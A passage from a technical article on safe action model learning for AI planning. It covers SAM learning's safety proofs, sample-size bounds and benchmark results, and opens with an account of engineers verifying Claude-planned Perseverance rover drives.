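For 28 years, human planners had mapped the rovers' routes by setting *waypoints*, fixed locations where a rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives of 8 and 10 December, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude worked from orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA calls these the first drives on another world planned by AI.

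The engineers had also given Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. In this respect the method resembles Stern and Juba's, since the knowledge came from earlier drives under human control and Claude didn't have to try anything on Mars. But Claude's plans came without a guarantee, so the engineers had to check them before sending them:

- Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path and revised its waypoints over several rounds.
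- The team ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. This tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, where the rover would be at each stage, and what hazards it might meet.
- The engineers reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Images from ground level, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely.

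NASA begins its account by describing a route created "without the input of human route planners", a description that fits the first draft better than the route the rover finally received. The ripples are an example of what an automatic check can miss. They weren't clear in Claude's images, and a person with better images corrected the route. The report that little needed correcting comes from Claude's developer, and two drives are too few to estimate an error rate.

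Even so, the checks avoided a problem that makes aircraft certification so hard. The engineers only had to establish that two particular routes were good enough, not that Claude plans well in general. In its September 2026 paper, EASA similarly suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This only works if there is time for the check. The rover team had time, but a collision-avoidance system has to act before anyone could review its advice.

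Despite the delay, Perseverance can also replan on board using AutoNav, a navigation system that steers it around obstacles between the waypoints. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the possible paths ahead of the rover as it compares them. According to Anthropic, AutoNav has only the rover's own view of the terrain and can't plan very far ahead, so the long-range route still comes from Earth. NASA's annotated image from orbit shows that the path Claude's waypoints would have produced lies very close to the one the rover took.

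The delay also doesn't prevent learning between drives. The two drives were two Martian days apart, so pictures from the first could reach the planners before the second. A lack of computing power is a likely obstacle for the nanobots, but it doesn't seem to be decisive for the rover, aircraft or medical software.

### The case for controlled updates

If an airline or hospital finds that a frozen model repeats a mistake, the model will keep making it until somebody installs a new version. The model's guarantee can also stop holding even though the model hasn't changed, because a new scanner or flight route can produce cases unlike the training data. EASA's September 2026 paper recommends that authorities ask how an operator will detect and manage such drift after a system goes into service. An operator that detects drift but has no permitted way to update the model must either switch the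 system off or keep using one that no longer fits its surroundings.

The ban on exploration still allows controlled updates. The system records what happens while it works, engineers train a new version offline, and they release it only after testing. The system never tries an action to see what will happen, so this is still offline learning, repeated at intervals.

Every new version is another chance to approve a bad one. Suppose the largest acceptable error rate is 1%, and a version passes if it makes no mistakes on a set of new test cases. With 299 cases, a version that exceeds the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. But if a manufacturer tests 20 versions that are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep this below 5%, each version's chance of passing must be at most 0.25%, which takes 597 new cases per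 version, about twice as many as for a single version.

Collecting a few hundred more images per update should be feasible for an X-ray program. If the largest acceptable error rate is one in a million, the same calculation gives about six million new cases for each version. This may explain part of the difference between the two fields, because the FDA can reasonably accept a plan for regular updates, whereas an aviation authority would need an enormous amount of evidence for each one.

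Retraining a neural network on new cases can change its behaviour on old ones, so a network that passed its last test may fail the next. A safe action model is easier to update. Under Stern and Juba's assumptions, new recordings of successful runs can only add situations in which it permits an action, and every plan it allowed before remains valid.

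## Safe action models and the proof that their plans succeed

A safe action model keeps all its old plans when new recordings arrive, which is only an advantage if those plans work. Stern and Juba prove that they do, without knowing the true model. The proof is short because a safe model only has to be right about an action in the states where it permits that action.

### Safe, consistent and accurate models

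Let $\mathit{pre}^*(a)$ be the true preconditions of action $a$, and $a^*(s)$ the state that really results from carrying it out in state $s$. A hat marks the learned versions. The learned model is *safe* if, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\widehat{\mathit{pre}}(a) \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\mathit{pre}^*(a) \subseteq s \ \text{ and } \ \hat a(s) = a^*(s)\big)$$

When a safe learned model permits an action in a state, the agent can carry it out there, and the next state is exactly the one predicted. This condition doesn't apply to states in which the model forbids the action, so a safe model may forbid many actions that would have worked.

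An *accurate* model contains the true preconditions and effects of every action. Every accurate model is safe, but many safe models are far from accurate, and a model can be close to accurate without being safe. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an unloading action learned with the right effects but one wrong precondition, which requires the package to be on the ground beside the truck instead of on the truck. Compared with the true action, this version scores 100% for effects and 50% for preconditions. Yet every unloading it permits would fail, because the package is never on the truck.

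A *consistent* model contradicts none of the recorded transitions. Juba and colleagues state this as three conditions on each transition: every precondition held in the state before, every effect holds in the state after, and no literal became true without being an effect. They give a simple counterexample to show that consistency is too weak a standard for a learned model. A model with the true effects of every action but no preconditions fits every successful run that anyone could record, because the recordings show only actions that worked and so can never contradict a model for permitting too much.

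Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. With this model, a planner can return the one-step plan "unload at C". The real truck is empty and at A, so the plan fails immediately. Planners tend to find faulty plans like this because they usually search for short plans, and a missing precondition makes plans shorter.

With at least one recorded run of the truck, the three properties combine like this:

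| Model | Consistent | Safe | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preconditions and effects | yes | yes | yes |
| True effects, no preconditions | yes | no | no |
| Every literal is a precondition, so nothing is permitted | no | yes | no |
| The strictest preconditions that fit the recordings, with every observed change as an effect | yes | yes | usually not |

A safe model is not always consistent with the recordings, though Juba and colleagues write that it is by definition. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) point out that a model permitting no actions is trivially "sound", their word for safe. Such a model is inconsistent with the recordings, which show actions being carried out. A useful safe model must also be consistent, and Stern and Juba's learner produces the kind in the bottom row.

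### Learning from three runs of the truck

The learning algorithm has three steps:

1. Give every action all literals as preconditions, and no effects.
2. For each recorded transition, delete from the action's preconditions every literal that was false in the state before.
3. For each recorded transition, add to the action's effects every literal that was false before and true after.

The order of the recordings doesn't matter, because the result is simply

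$$\widehat{\mathit{pre}}(a) = \bigcap_{(s,a,s')} s, \qquad \widehat{\mathit{eff}}(a) = \bigcup_{(s,a,s')} (s' \setminus s)$$

where both formulas run over all recorded transitions of $a$. The learned preconditions are what all the states before the action had in common, and the learned effects are all the changes that anyone saw it make. An action that never appears in a recording keeps both "the truck is at A" and "the truck is not at A" as preconditions. They can't both hold, so the model never permits the action.

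Stern and Juba's example run is the delivery already described, in which the truck fetches the package from B and takes it to C. Juba and colleagues add two shorter runs, which both start with the truck and the package at A. In one of them, the truck leaves the package behind and drives to B and then to C. In the other, it loads the package and drives to B. All three runs contain the move from A to B, and its preconditions shrink as the learner reads them:

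| After reading | State before the move | Truck literals left | Package literals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | all 6 | all 8 |
| the delivery | truck at A, package at B | at A, not at B, not at C | at B, not at A, not at C, not on truck |
| the empty drive | truck at A, package at A | at A, not at B, not at C | not at C, not on truck |
| the loaded drive | truck at A, package on truck | at A, not at B, not at C | not at C |

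From the delivery, the learner infers that driving from A to B has the effects "the truck is at B" and "the truck is not at A", and later recordings don't change them. After the delivery alone, the model permits this move only while the package is waiting at B, though the truck doesn't need the package to be there. The empty drive removes that precondition. The loaded drive then shows that a loaded truck can also drive from A to B. The precondition "the package is not at C" is also unnecessary, but it remains until a recording shows the truck leaving A for B while the package is at C. The two extra preconditions "the truck is not at B" and "the truck is not at C" are harmless, since a truck at A is never at B or C.

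Loading at B occurs only in the delivery, so it keeps all seven literals from the state before as preconditions. In this domain, the extra preconditions don't rule out any valid loading, because "the truck is at B" and "the package is at B" already determine the other five. With a second package, the model would permit loading the first only while the second was where it was in the recording.

Stern and Juba write the same domain with two variables, the truck's place and the package's place, instead of seven facts. A precondition can only fix a variable at one value. The delivery and the empty drive show the package at two different places before the move from A to B, so the learner drops the package from that move's preconditions. It now lets a loaded truck make that move, although neither recording shows this. This is safe only because the two-variable language cannot express the precondition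 "the package is not on the truck". If the move really has that precondition, the domain lies outside the language, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Why every plan works

The proof compares the learned model with the true one and begins with two inclusions:

$$\mathit{pre}^*(a) \subseteq \widehat{\mathit{pre}}(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \widehat{\mathit{eff}}(a) \subseteq \mathit{eff}^*(a)$$

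The true preconditions are among the learned ones, because a true precondition held every time somebody carried out the action, so the learner never had a reason to delete it. The learned effects are among the true ones, because a literal can only have changed from false to true if the action made it true. (In the extended version of their paper, Juba and colleagues print the first inclusion the wrong way round in the sentences after the formula. The formula itself is correct.)

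The agent can therefore carry out every action the learned model permits, because whenever all the learned preconditions hold, all the true ones hold too.

The prediction needs more care because the learner may have missed some effects. Suppose unloading also switches on the truck's warning lights, but the lights were already on in every recording. The recordings never show unloading change the lights, so "the lights are on" is missing from the learned effects, and the model looks dangerously incomplete.

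But the lights were on before every recorded unloading, so the learner has kept "the lights are on" as a precondition. The learned model therefore permits unloading only when the lights are already on, and the missing effect makes no difference. The same argument works for any missing effect $l$ of any recorded action. Because $l$ is a true effect, it held after every recorded use of the action. If it had been false before any of those uses, the learner would have added it to the effects. So $l$ held before all of them and is still a learned precondition. This means $l$ is already true whenever the learned model permits the action. Making it true again changes nothing, so the learned and true models predict the same next state.

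Aineto and Scala express this step as an equation:

$$\widehat{\mathit{eff}}(a) = \Big(\bigcap_{(s,a,s')} s'\Big) \setminus \widehat{\mathit{pre}}(a)$$

The intersection contains every literal that held after every recorded use of the action, and so every literal that could be an effect. Removing the learned preconditions leaves exactly the observed changes. Any literal that may or may not be an effect is therefore a learned precondition.

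A plan works if each of its steps works. The start state is the same in the learned model and the true one. The learned model permits the first action there, so the agent can carry it out and arrives in the predicted state, where the same reasoning applies to the next action. The agent therefore ends in the state that the planner calculated, which satisfies the goal. This means Stern and Juba can pass the learned model to any ordinary planner. Unlike the argument for approximate completeness, this one has no ε or δ, and it holds for any set of recordings, however small or unrepresentative.

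The proof depends on the learner's assumption that an action's preconditions form a list joined by "and". Suppose there are two packages, and the bridge between A and B can hold either of them but not both. In one recording the truck crosses with package 1 while package 2 is at B, and in another it crosses with package 2 while package 1 is at B. Neither "package 1 is not on the truck" nor "package 2 is not on the truck" is true in both states, so the learner deletes both conditions. The model then permits the truck to cross with both packages, and the bridge collapses. The true precondition was that package 1 *or* package 2 is not on the truck, which no list joined by "and" can express.

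Only a recorded failure would reveal this mistake, because no list joined by "and" fits the two successful crossings and also rules out the crossing with both packages. Aineto and Scala's program VSLAM, which also learns from failures, keeps track of every model that still fits the data. When none is left, it can report that the recordings contain errors or that the true model lies outside the language. Stern and Juba's learner learns only from successful runs, so somebody has to check beforehand that the language can express the true model.

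### Why no bolder model is justified

Given only the recording of the delivery, the learner allows a truck to drive from A to B only while a package is waiting at B. Real trucks don't need this condition, but the learner can't safely drop it, because the recording is equally compatible with a road whose barrier opens only when there is a package to collect at B. If that barrier exists, a plan that drives the truck from A to B with no package waiting at B will fail.

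The same holds for every learned precondition. If a less restrictive model permits an action in a state where the learned model forbids it, at least one learned precondition is false in that state. That literal was true in every recorded state where the action was taken, so it may be a true precondition, and if it is, the action fails.

Juba and colleagues call the learned model the strongest safe action model, and their theorem compares it with any model that is safe and consistent with the recordings. Read literally, this can't be correct, because the true model is also safe and consistent and usually permits more. The proof instead supports the description in their introduction, that no other model permitting more "can be proven safe with the given trajectories".

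Aineto and Scala build this into the definition. The learner doesn't know which of the consistent models is the true one, so they require a sound model to be safe with respect to all of them. If $T_M$ is the set of transitions that a model $M$ permits, their theorem says that the learned model $\hat M$ satisfies

$$T_{\hat M} = \bigcap_{M \text{ consistent}} T_M$$

The learned model permits exactly those transitions on which all consistent models agree. A safe model cannot permit more, because the learned model is itself consistent and so might be the true one, in which case any additional transition would be a mistake.

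They also construct the opposite extreme, a *complete* model, which permits everything that at least one consistent model permits. Its plans often fail, but it is useful when the planner finds no plan with the safe model. In that case, the problem may be unsolvable, or there may be too few recordings. If there is no plan with the complete model either, the problem is unsolvable, and collecting more recordings would not help.

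The complete model needs recorded failures to be useful. Successful runs never prove that a precondition is necessary, so with successes alone the complete model permits every action in every state. Aineto and Scala added failures by trying random actions in the states that solution plans passed through, and tested both models on four benchmark domains. The complete model generally classified transitions better after a few recordings, but the safe model usually did better after more.

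### Learning "move" once for every truck and road

To permit more from the same recordings, a learner must assume more about the world. *Lifted* learning assumes that an action works the same way for all objects of a type. Stern and Juba's original algorithm is *grounded*, so it treats moving from A to B and moving from B to C as unrelated actions and learns nothing about one from the other. It needs at least 12 recorded transitions to learn the truck domain, one for each grounded action. (Juba and colleagues give the minimum as 10, but they count only four of the six moves.) In Transport, a larger delivery domain from the International Planning Competition, three lifted actions stand for up to 3,600 grounded ones. A grounded model also doesn't cover new objects, so a model learned for stacking eight blocks can't handle a ninth.

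Juba and colleagues' lifted version, called SAM (Safe Action Model) learning, replaces the objects in each recorded transition with placeholders. For the action "move", the placeholders are the truck, its origin and its destination. In a move from A to B, "the truck is at A" becomes "the truck is at the origin". The initial list of preconditions contains only literals that these placeholders can express. "Move" has four: the truck is at the origin, it is at the destination, and the negations of both. After one recorded move, only "the truck is at the origin" and "the truck is not at the destination" remain. The first is the true precondition, and the second is a harmless extra.

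The package doesn't appear in this list, because "move" has no placeholder for a package. The spurious condition that the grounded learner needed several recordings to remove is therefore absent from the start.

The delivery run contains all three lifted actions, so the learner needs no other recording in this domain. The planner can now solve the earlier job of fetching the package from A and taking it to B, which it could not do with the grounded learner's model.

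The recording still contains no evidence that the road from A to B can bear a loaded truck. The lifted learner treats all roads as alike and ignores the load, because its description of "move" can't express those differences. If the road has a weak bridge, the plan fails despite the theorem. The safety proof carries over almost unchanged, but it also needs the assumption that each action has the right placeholders. This is often easy to check, and the assumption is worth making when there are many objects, because the number of recordings the learner needs then depends on the size of the lifted model and not on the number of trucks or places.

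Lifted learning can also be ambiguous when one object fills two placeholders. Suppose the action is "x sends a file to y". In the only recording, Ann sends a file to herself, and afterwards her log has an entry. The system might log files for the sender, for the recipient or for both. A safe model can let Bob send a file to Carl only if both of them already have an entry, because then the uncertain effect changes nothing. A second recording may resolve this. If Bob already has an entry when he sends a file to Carl, and Carl still has none afterwards, the system doesn't log files for recipients, so it must have logged Ann's file because she was the sender.

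Plain SAM learning avoids the problem by assuming that different placeholders always stand for different objects. For domains where this doesn't hold, Juba and colleagues provide an extended version, E-SAM, which splits an uncertain action into several variants and permits each only where its result is certain. They prove that this model is also safe, and that no other model justified by the same data permits more. The number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved questions, because ordinary planning languages can't express "this effect or that one".

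### Learners without a safety guarantee

Most programs that learn action models look for something other than safety. Stern and colleagues and Juba and colleagues describe how the best-known ones work:

- **ARMS** turns the recordings into a large set of weighted logical constraints and looks for the model that satisfies as much of the total weight as possible. Its rules favour a short explanation of the recordings. The resulting model may have too few preconditions or too many, and too few is the dangerous case.
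- **LOCM** needs only the sequences of actions, without any states. It infers what condition each object must be in from the order in which actions involve it. For instance, if recordings always alternate between loading and unloading a package, the package must have at least two conditions, one that allows loading and one that allows unloading.
- **FAMA** treats learning as a planning problem in its own right. The "actions" in this problem build up an action model piece by piece, and the goal is a model that fits the recordings. It can also handle recordings in which parts of the states are missing.

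FAMA's developers prove that it is "sound and complete", but neither property guarantees that a plan will work. As Juba and colleagues explain, soundness here means that the learned model is consistent with the recordings, and completeness means that FAMA finds a consistent model if there is one. The model without preconditions is also consistent with the recordings, yet its plans can fail.

When Juba and colleagues compared FAMA with SAM on twelve benchmark domains, both programs eventually found the correct model in every domain. But the user of a learned model doesn't have the correct one to compare it with, and so can't tell whether FAMA has found it yet. FAMA may also drop a correct precondition it had already found as it reads more recordings. SAM never does, because it deletes only preconditions that the recordings have refuted.

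LOCM lacks this guarantee, but it can learn from a log of commands alone, whereas SAM learning also requires complete and correct states.

### How often do unsafe models lead to failed plans?

The obvious way to test a learned model is to make plans with it, carry them out and count the failures. Stern and colleagues reviewed how researchers had tested nine learning programs and found that only two, OffLAM and NOLAM, had been tested this way. They recommend reporting a *false plan ratio* alongside the share of problems that the planner solves with the learned model.

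Both figures are necessary because a success rate alone doesn't distinguish a planner that finds no plan from one whose plan breaks down halfway. For the nanobots or the truck on the weak bridge, that difference matters most. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) introduces a learner called OHCAM and compares it with several others, including a member of the SAM family, on six benchmark domains. Its measure is the share of tasks that a learner's plans complete, so it doesn't separate the two outcomes.

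As of October 2026, there seems to be no published false plan ratio for action models written by language models, and the existing tests measure other things. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 language models on adding new actions to planning domains from written instructions. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-instruct and Mistral-Large2 did best, while some others kept breaking the syntax rules. The ranking no longer matters much because the models are old, but the choice of measures still matters. These included whether a program could read the result and whether the resulting problems were solvable. An action model without preconditions would do very well on solvability, since leaving out preconditions can only make more problems appear solvable.

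The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes a more relevant test, in which researchers had a language model turn the actions of a known domain into ordinary text and then rebuild the domain from that text. They counted the two domains as equivalent if the same sequences of actions were valid plans in both. This is stricter than safety, which only requires that every plan valid in the rebuilt domain is also valid in the original. A rebuilt domain can fail the test by excluding valid plans or by allowing plans that don't work, so the share of equivalent domains doesn't show how often plans would fail.

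Engineers could check a language model's draft against recordings and would probably find some of its errors, but making it safe would remove most of what it adds. By Aineto and Scala's theorem, wherever the draft permits an action that the SAM model forbids, the action fails under at least one model that fits all the recordings. Using the draft there means trusting what the language model learned about trucks and bridges from text.

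## How often a safe model finds no plan

A planner that refuses to rely on such guesses will sometimes find no plan for a job that any driver could do. Stern and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave SAM ten recordings in each of 20 benchmark domains and then tested the learned models on up to ten new problems per domain, all of them solvable. Every plan that the planner found with a SAM model worked. In 13 domains it solved all the problems, and in the other seven it did less well:

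| Domain | Problems solved | Valid uses of actions that the model permits |
|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 90% | 93% |
| Parking | 90% | 89% |
| Barman | 80% | 92% |
| Rovers | 20% | 75% |
| Elevators | 10% | 87% |
| Nomystery | 0% | 67% |
| TPP | 0% | 27% |

The right-hand column averages over each domain's actions, so it is a poor guide to how many problems a model solves. The Elevators model permits 87% of the valid uses but solved only one problem in ten, while the Satellite model permits 77% and solved them all. If nearly every plan needs a particular step, one unnecessary precondition on that step blocks nearly every plan. Models that also describe quantities can be even stricter. In one evaluation in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), the safe models' actions were applicable in at most 36% of the states.

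Stern and colleagues attribute most of SAM's unsolved problems to unnecessary negative preconditions, such as "the package is not at C". OffLAM, a learner that assumes no action has a negative precondition, solved every problem in 18 of the 20 domains. Its assumption is true in all 20, but every OffLAM plan failed in the other two. In one of these, Goldminer, the recordings never show that a particular action makes a certain fact false. Both learners missed this effect, but SAM required the fact to be false before the action, so the missing effect did no harm and SAM solved every problem.

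A learner could safely drop negative preconditions if somebody knew that no action needs one and that an action makes a fact false only if it requires that fact to be true. The recordings would then show every case of an action making a fact false. The second condition holds in 17 of the 20 domains, including Elevators and Nomystery. Some problems therefore went unsolved because the learner lacked knowledge that an engineer could perhaps have supplied.

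### Adequate models

Approximate completeness limits how often a plan may be missing. Stern and Juba define it using an unknown probability distribution $D$ over triples, each consisting of a start state, a goal and a trajectory that leads from one to the other. The recordings are $m$ independent draws from $D$. A new job is the start state and goal of one more draw, whose trajectory the learner does not see. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the learner must produce a model that leaves at most a fraction ε of such jobs without a plan.

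$D$ can be anything, such as the output of a planning program or the habits of one driver. The learner uses only the recorded states and actions, so it doesn't need to know what the drivers were trying to achieve.

The proof relies on the trajectory that the learner does not see. If the learned model permits every step of that trajectory, the trajectory is itself a plan for the new job, and since the model is safe, it also predicts each state along the way correctly. A planner with enough time will then find this plan or another one. This means we only have to ask how often a new trajectory contains a step that the model forbids. Juba and colleagues call a model $\hat M$ *ε-adequate* if

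$$\Pr_{T \sim D}\big[\,T \text{ contains a transition } (s,a,s') \text{ with } \widehat{\mathit{pre}}(a) \not\subseteq s\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

An adequate model may forbid most of what a truck can do, as long as it permits what drivers usually do with it.

A learned model doesn't change between jobs, so if it has no plan for a job today, it will have none for the same job tomorrow. With ε at 5%, the jobs without a plan will mostly be of a kind that the recordings rarely show. These may be the most important jobs, since emergencies are rare too. A company can respond by deliberately recording some emergency runs. The guarantee for ordinary jobs still holds, since a safe model keeps all its old plans.

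### Why an inadequate model rarely survives

Consider one particular model that is not ε-adequate. Each recording has a probability greater than ε of containing a step that this model forbids. When the learner reads such a step, it deletes the precondition that was false there, so it can no longer end up with this model. The model survives only if none of the $m$ recordings contains such a step, and the probability of that is at most

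$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

With ε at 5%, this is about 0.6% after 100 recordings and six in a hundred million after 324.

The second number has to be so small because there are many inadequate models, and the learner could end up with any of them. Let $S$ be the number of ways to bind a fact to the placeholders of an action. For each of these, the model may contain the fact as a precondition, or its negation, or neither, and the same three options exist for the effects. That makes $3^{2S}$ models. Adding up the survival probabilities of all the inadequate ones gives at most $3^{2S} e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This total is at most δ if

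$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(2 \ln 3 \cdot S + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big), \qquad S = \sum_{F,A}\,\prod_t \mathit{arity}(A,t)^{\mathit{arity}(F,t)}$$

Here $\mathit{arity}(A,t)$ is the number of placeholders of type $t$ in action $A$, and $\mathit{arity}(F,t)$ the number of objects of type $t$ in fact $F$. For the truck domain the products are:

| Fact | Move | Load | Unload |
|---|---|---|---|
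| The truck is at a location | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The package is on the truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The package is at a location | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Move" has two placeholders for locations, and the truck's location can fill either. It has none for a package, which explains the zeros. Juba and colleagues give a figure of 324 recordings for ε and δ at 5%, but they leave out the last row, so their $S$ is 6. With that row, $S$ is 8 and the formula gives 412.

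Reducing ε takes far more additional recordings than reducing δ by the same factor. Dividing δ by a thousand raises the number needed from 412 to 550, whereas dividing ε by a thousand raises it to about 411,000.

The bound is also looser than necessary. Whether a model is adequate depends only on its preconditions, so we can ignore effects and count only the possible sets of preconditions, with one extra option for an action that no recording contains. 240 recordings are then enough, instead of 412.

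### The grounded bound

Stern and Juba's bound for the original learner, which treats every grounded action separately, is

$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of grounded actions, $|X|$ the number of variables and $d$ the largest number of values that a variable can have. The truck domain has 12 grounded actions and two variables, and the package's place has four possible values. Neither paper applies the formula to this domain, but with ε and δ at 5% it gives about 7,260 recordings.

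The proof deals separately with actions that may be missing from the recordings. An action that occurs in at least a fraction $\varepsilon/(2|A|)$ of trajectories will very probably appear in the recordings. Rarer actions may be missing, but together they occur in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of trajectories. This is half of the permitted $\varepsilon$, and the other half covers preconditions that are still too strict.

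In that second part, Stern and Juba count $d$ options for each variable in a precondition. There are $d + 1$, because a precondition can also leave the variable out. Juba and colleagues correctly count three options for true-or-false facts. For the truck, 7,260 recordings are still more than the proof needs, because with the corrected count about 1,700 are enough for the preconditions and 2,964 are enough to catch the actions.

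With 20 locations instead of three, the truck has 420 grounded actions, and the grounded bound rises to about 820,000 recordings. The lifted bound stays at 412 because adding locations doesn't add placeholders.

### One or two recordings in twelve domains

Even 412 recordings seem far too many for a domain in which the lifted learner can learn everything it needs from a single delivery. The bound is this high because it has to hold for every possible distribution, including one in which drivers almost never load anything. When Juba and colleagues compared SAM with FAMA, they also measured how many recordings the learner needs on ordinary planning problems.

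They generated problems in the twelve domains and solved them with a planner called Madagascar, which had the true action models. They then gave the resulting trajectories to SAM and to FAMA, one transition at a time, and stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the true one. SAM needed two trajectories in Parking and one in every other domain. These are some of the numbers of transitions:

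| Problem | SAM | FAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Floortile, 3 × 3 tiles | 13 | 22 |
| Floortile, 5 × 4 tiles | 16 | 52 |
| Parking, 4 cars | 13 | 20 |
| Parking, 14 cars | 72 | 98 |
| Blocks, 14 blocks | 42 | 72 |
| Hanoi, 6 disks | 3 | 3 |

In Parking, the number of transitions rises with the number of cars while the number of trajectories stays at two. This agrees with the theorem, which is stated in terms of trajectories and doesn't depend on the number of objects.

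These results are encouraging, but a real user wouldn't have the true model and so couldn't have known when to stop. The results may also be optimistic. In a later experiment by Stern and colleagues, Floortile and Parking were among the domains where the planner still missed 10% of the problems after SAM was given ten recordings. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much.

Aineto and Scala offer a stopping rule that doesn't require the true model. Their program keeps the strictest and the most permissive preconditions that fit the data, and once the two coincide, only the true preconditions are left. For any action that has preconditions, this requires recorded failures, because successful runs alone leave the permissive version with none. In some domains the two can never coincide. For example, SAM's precondition "the truck is not at the destination" is superfluous for "move",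 but the data could show this only if a truck were in two places at once, which is impossible.

A more practical check follows from the definition of adequacy. The user fixes the learned model, collects 59 new runs from the same source and checks whether the model permits every step in them. If more than 5% of all runs contain a step the model forbids, the chance that none of the 59 does is below 5%. The check does not require the true model or any action by the agent, because other people carried out the runs. If the model fails, the user can add the new runs to the recordings, learn the model again and test it on fresh runs, although repeated attempts require larger tests.

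With this check, a user may need far fewer than 412 recordings. The bound is still useful for anyone who must decide how many to collect before seeing any.

### Impossible jobs and missing plans

So far, every job has had a solution, but real customers also ask for deliveries to places that no road reaches. The planner returns the same result for these impossible jobs as for jobs that the recordings don't cover.

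Suppose a share μ of new jobs is solvable. The planner finds a plan for at least a share μ(1 − ε) of all jobs, and never for an unsolvable one, because its plans always work. Among the jobs without a plan, the share that could have been solved is therefore at most

$$\Pr(\text{solvable} \mid \text{no plan}) \le \frac{\varepsilon\mu}{1-(1-\varepsilon)\mu}$$

To keep this below a limit γ (gamma), it is enough that

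$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma(1-\mu)}{\mu(1-\gamma)}$$

Stern and Juba print $1+\gamma$ in the denominator instead of $1-\gamma$ and call the two inequalities equivalent. Their version is stricter than necessary, so it still keeps the limit, but with γ at 5% it requires about a tenth more recordings. The table uses the corrected formula, with γ and δ at 5% and the lifted bound for the truck:

| Solvable share of jobs | Solvable share of jobs without a plan, if ε = 5% | ε needed to bring this down to 5% | Recordings needed |
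|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | up to 4.8% | 5.3% | 391 |
| 90% | up to 31% | 0.58% | 3,519 |
| 99% | up to 83% | 0.053% | 38,699 |

If half of all orders are impossible, failing to find a plan is good evidence that this order is one of them. A company that accepts only sensible orders should instead conclude that the order is possible and look for a gap in the recordings.

The demonstrator's limits weaken the evidence further. Planning is hard, so the program or person that produced the recordings will have failed on some solvable jobs, leaving no trajectories for them. Stern and Juba therefore suggest reading μ as the share of jobs that the demonstrator could solve. The guarantee then covers only those jobs. The planner may solve others by combining recorded actions in a new order, but if it fails on one, the user learns little about whether that job is possible.

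These results concern shares of jobs. To show that a particular job is impossible, the user needs a complete model like Aineto and Scala's, which permits everything that any consistent model permits.

### When the jobs change

Both bounds assume that new jobs come from the same distribution as the recordings. Suppose the depot starts accepting a new kind of order, which grows to 20% of its jobs. In the worst case, the planner finds no plan for any of these new orders, and the share of jobs without a plan rises from 5% to 24%.

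The plans it does find still work, whether a job is common, rare or entirely new, because the safety proof treats each action in each state separately and never uses the probability of that state. The proof does require that the actions themselves haven't changed, so it doesn't cover crossing a bridge that has weakened since the last recording.

Even when the jobs stay the same, planning changes which states the agent visits. Stern and colleagues point out that a planner can systematically exploit errors in a learned model if those errors make a goal look easier to reach. A model that predicts correctly in 99% of the recorded states may therefore be wrong in many of the states its plans pass through. A safe model has no such errors to exploit, because it is right wherever it permits an action.

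The recordings must also be independent. If one driver does the same round every morning, 412 recordings of that round may contain little more information than the first.

### What to do without a plan

A planner that finds no plan has either searched all the possibilities or run out of time, and the first step is to find out which. If it ran out of time, it needs a faster computer or a better search method, and more recordings may not help.

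A missing plan is much less dangerous than a plan that fails halfway, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The truck is still parked, and a doctor can choose another treatment before anyone injects the nanobots. But this holds only where doing nothing is acceptable. An aircraft that needs a new plan in mid-flight can't wait for one, so its designers have to prepare a fallback for every state in which the planner might find no plan.

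The experiments in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) show that a warning achieves little without a fallback. The planner works in a learned model of its surroundings and labels each step as certified, infeasible or not converged. Between a fifth and a quarter of the test episodes ended in a violation of the safety limits, and most of these violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe. The agent carried out these plans because it had no alternative. The paper suggests a fallback controller as a natural next step.

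If no action may fail, the system cannot switch to a more permissive model as NOAM does. A planner can still use such a model to work out what is missing. Any plan it finds there contains at least one step that the safe model forbids, and an engineer can look at the preconditions that block that step. Aineto and Scala speculate that a learner would progress faster by concentrating on the region where the consistent models still disagree.

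The simplest remedy is for a person to do the job and record it. The learner always gains information from the recording. If the safe model had allowed every step, an exhaustive search would have found a plan, so the recording must include a step that the model did not allow. Either that step's action was missing from all earlier recordings, or the learner can now delete at least one of the action's preconditions.

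The lifted truck domain has three actions to see for the first time and, after that, at most eight preconditions to delete, so people have to step in for at most 11 jobs. This holds regardless of the order in which jobs arrive or how much their distribution changes. The limit is not probabilistic, but it assumes that every action fits the planning language and that somebody can do the job when the planner can't.

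## Conditional effects, quantities, several agents and hidden facts

Real actions often don't fit that language. A medicine may harm only some patients, driving uses up fuel, two robots may act at the same moment, and a camera may miss much of what happens. Since 2021, Juba, Stern and their colleagues have adapted SAM learning to each of these cases. The learner still relies only on what it can prove from the recordings and its assumptions, so its plans work if those assumptions hold. The adapted versions usually need more recordings or produce a model so complicated that planning with it is difficult.

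### One object in two roles

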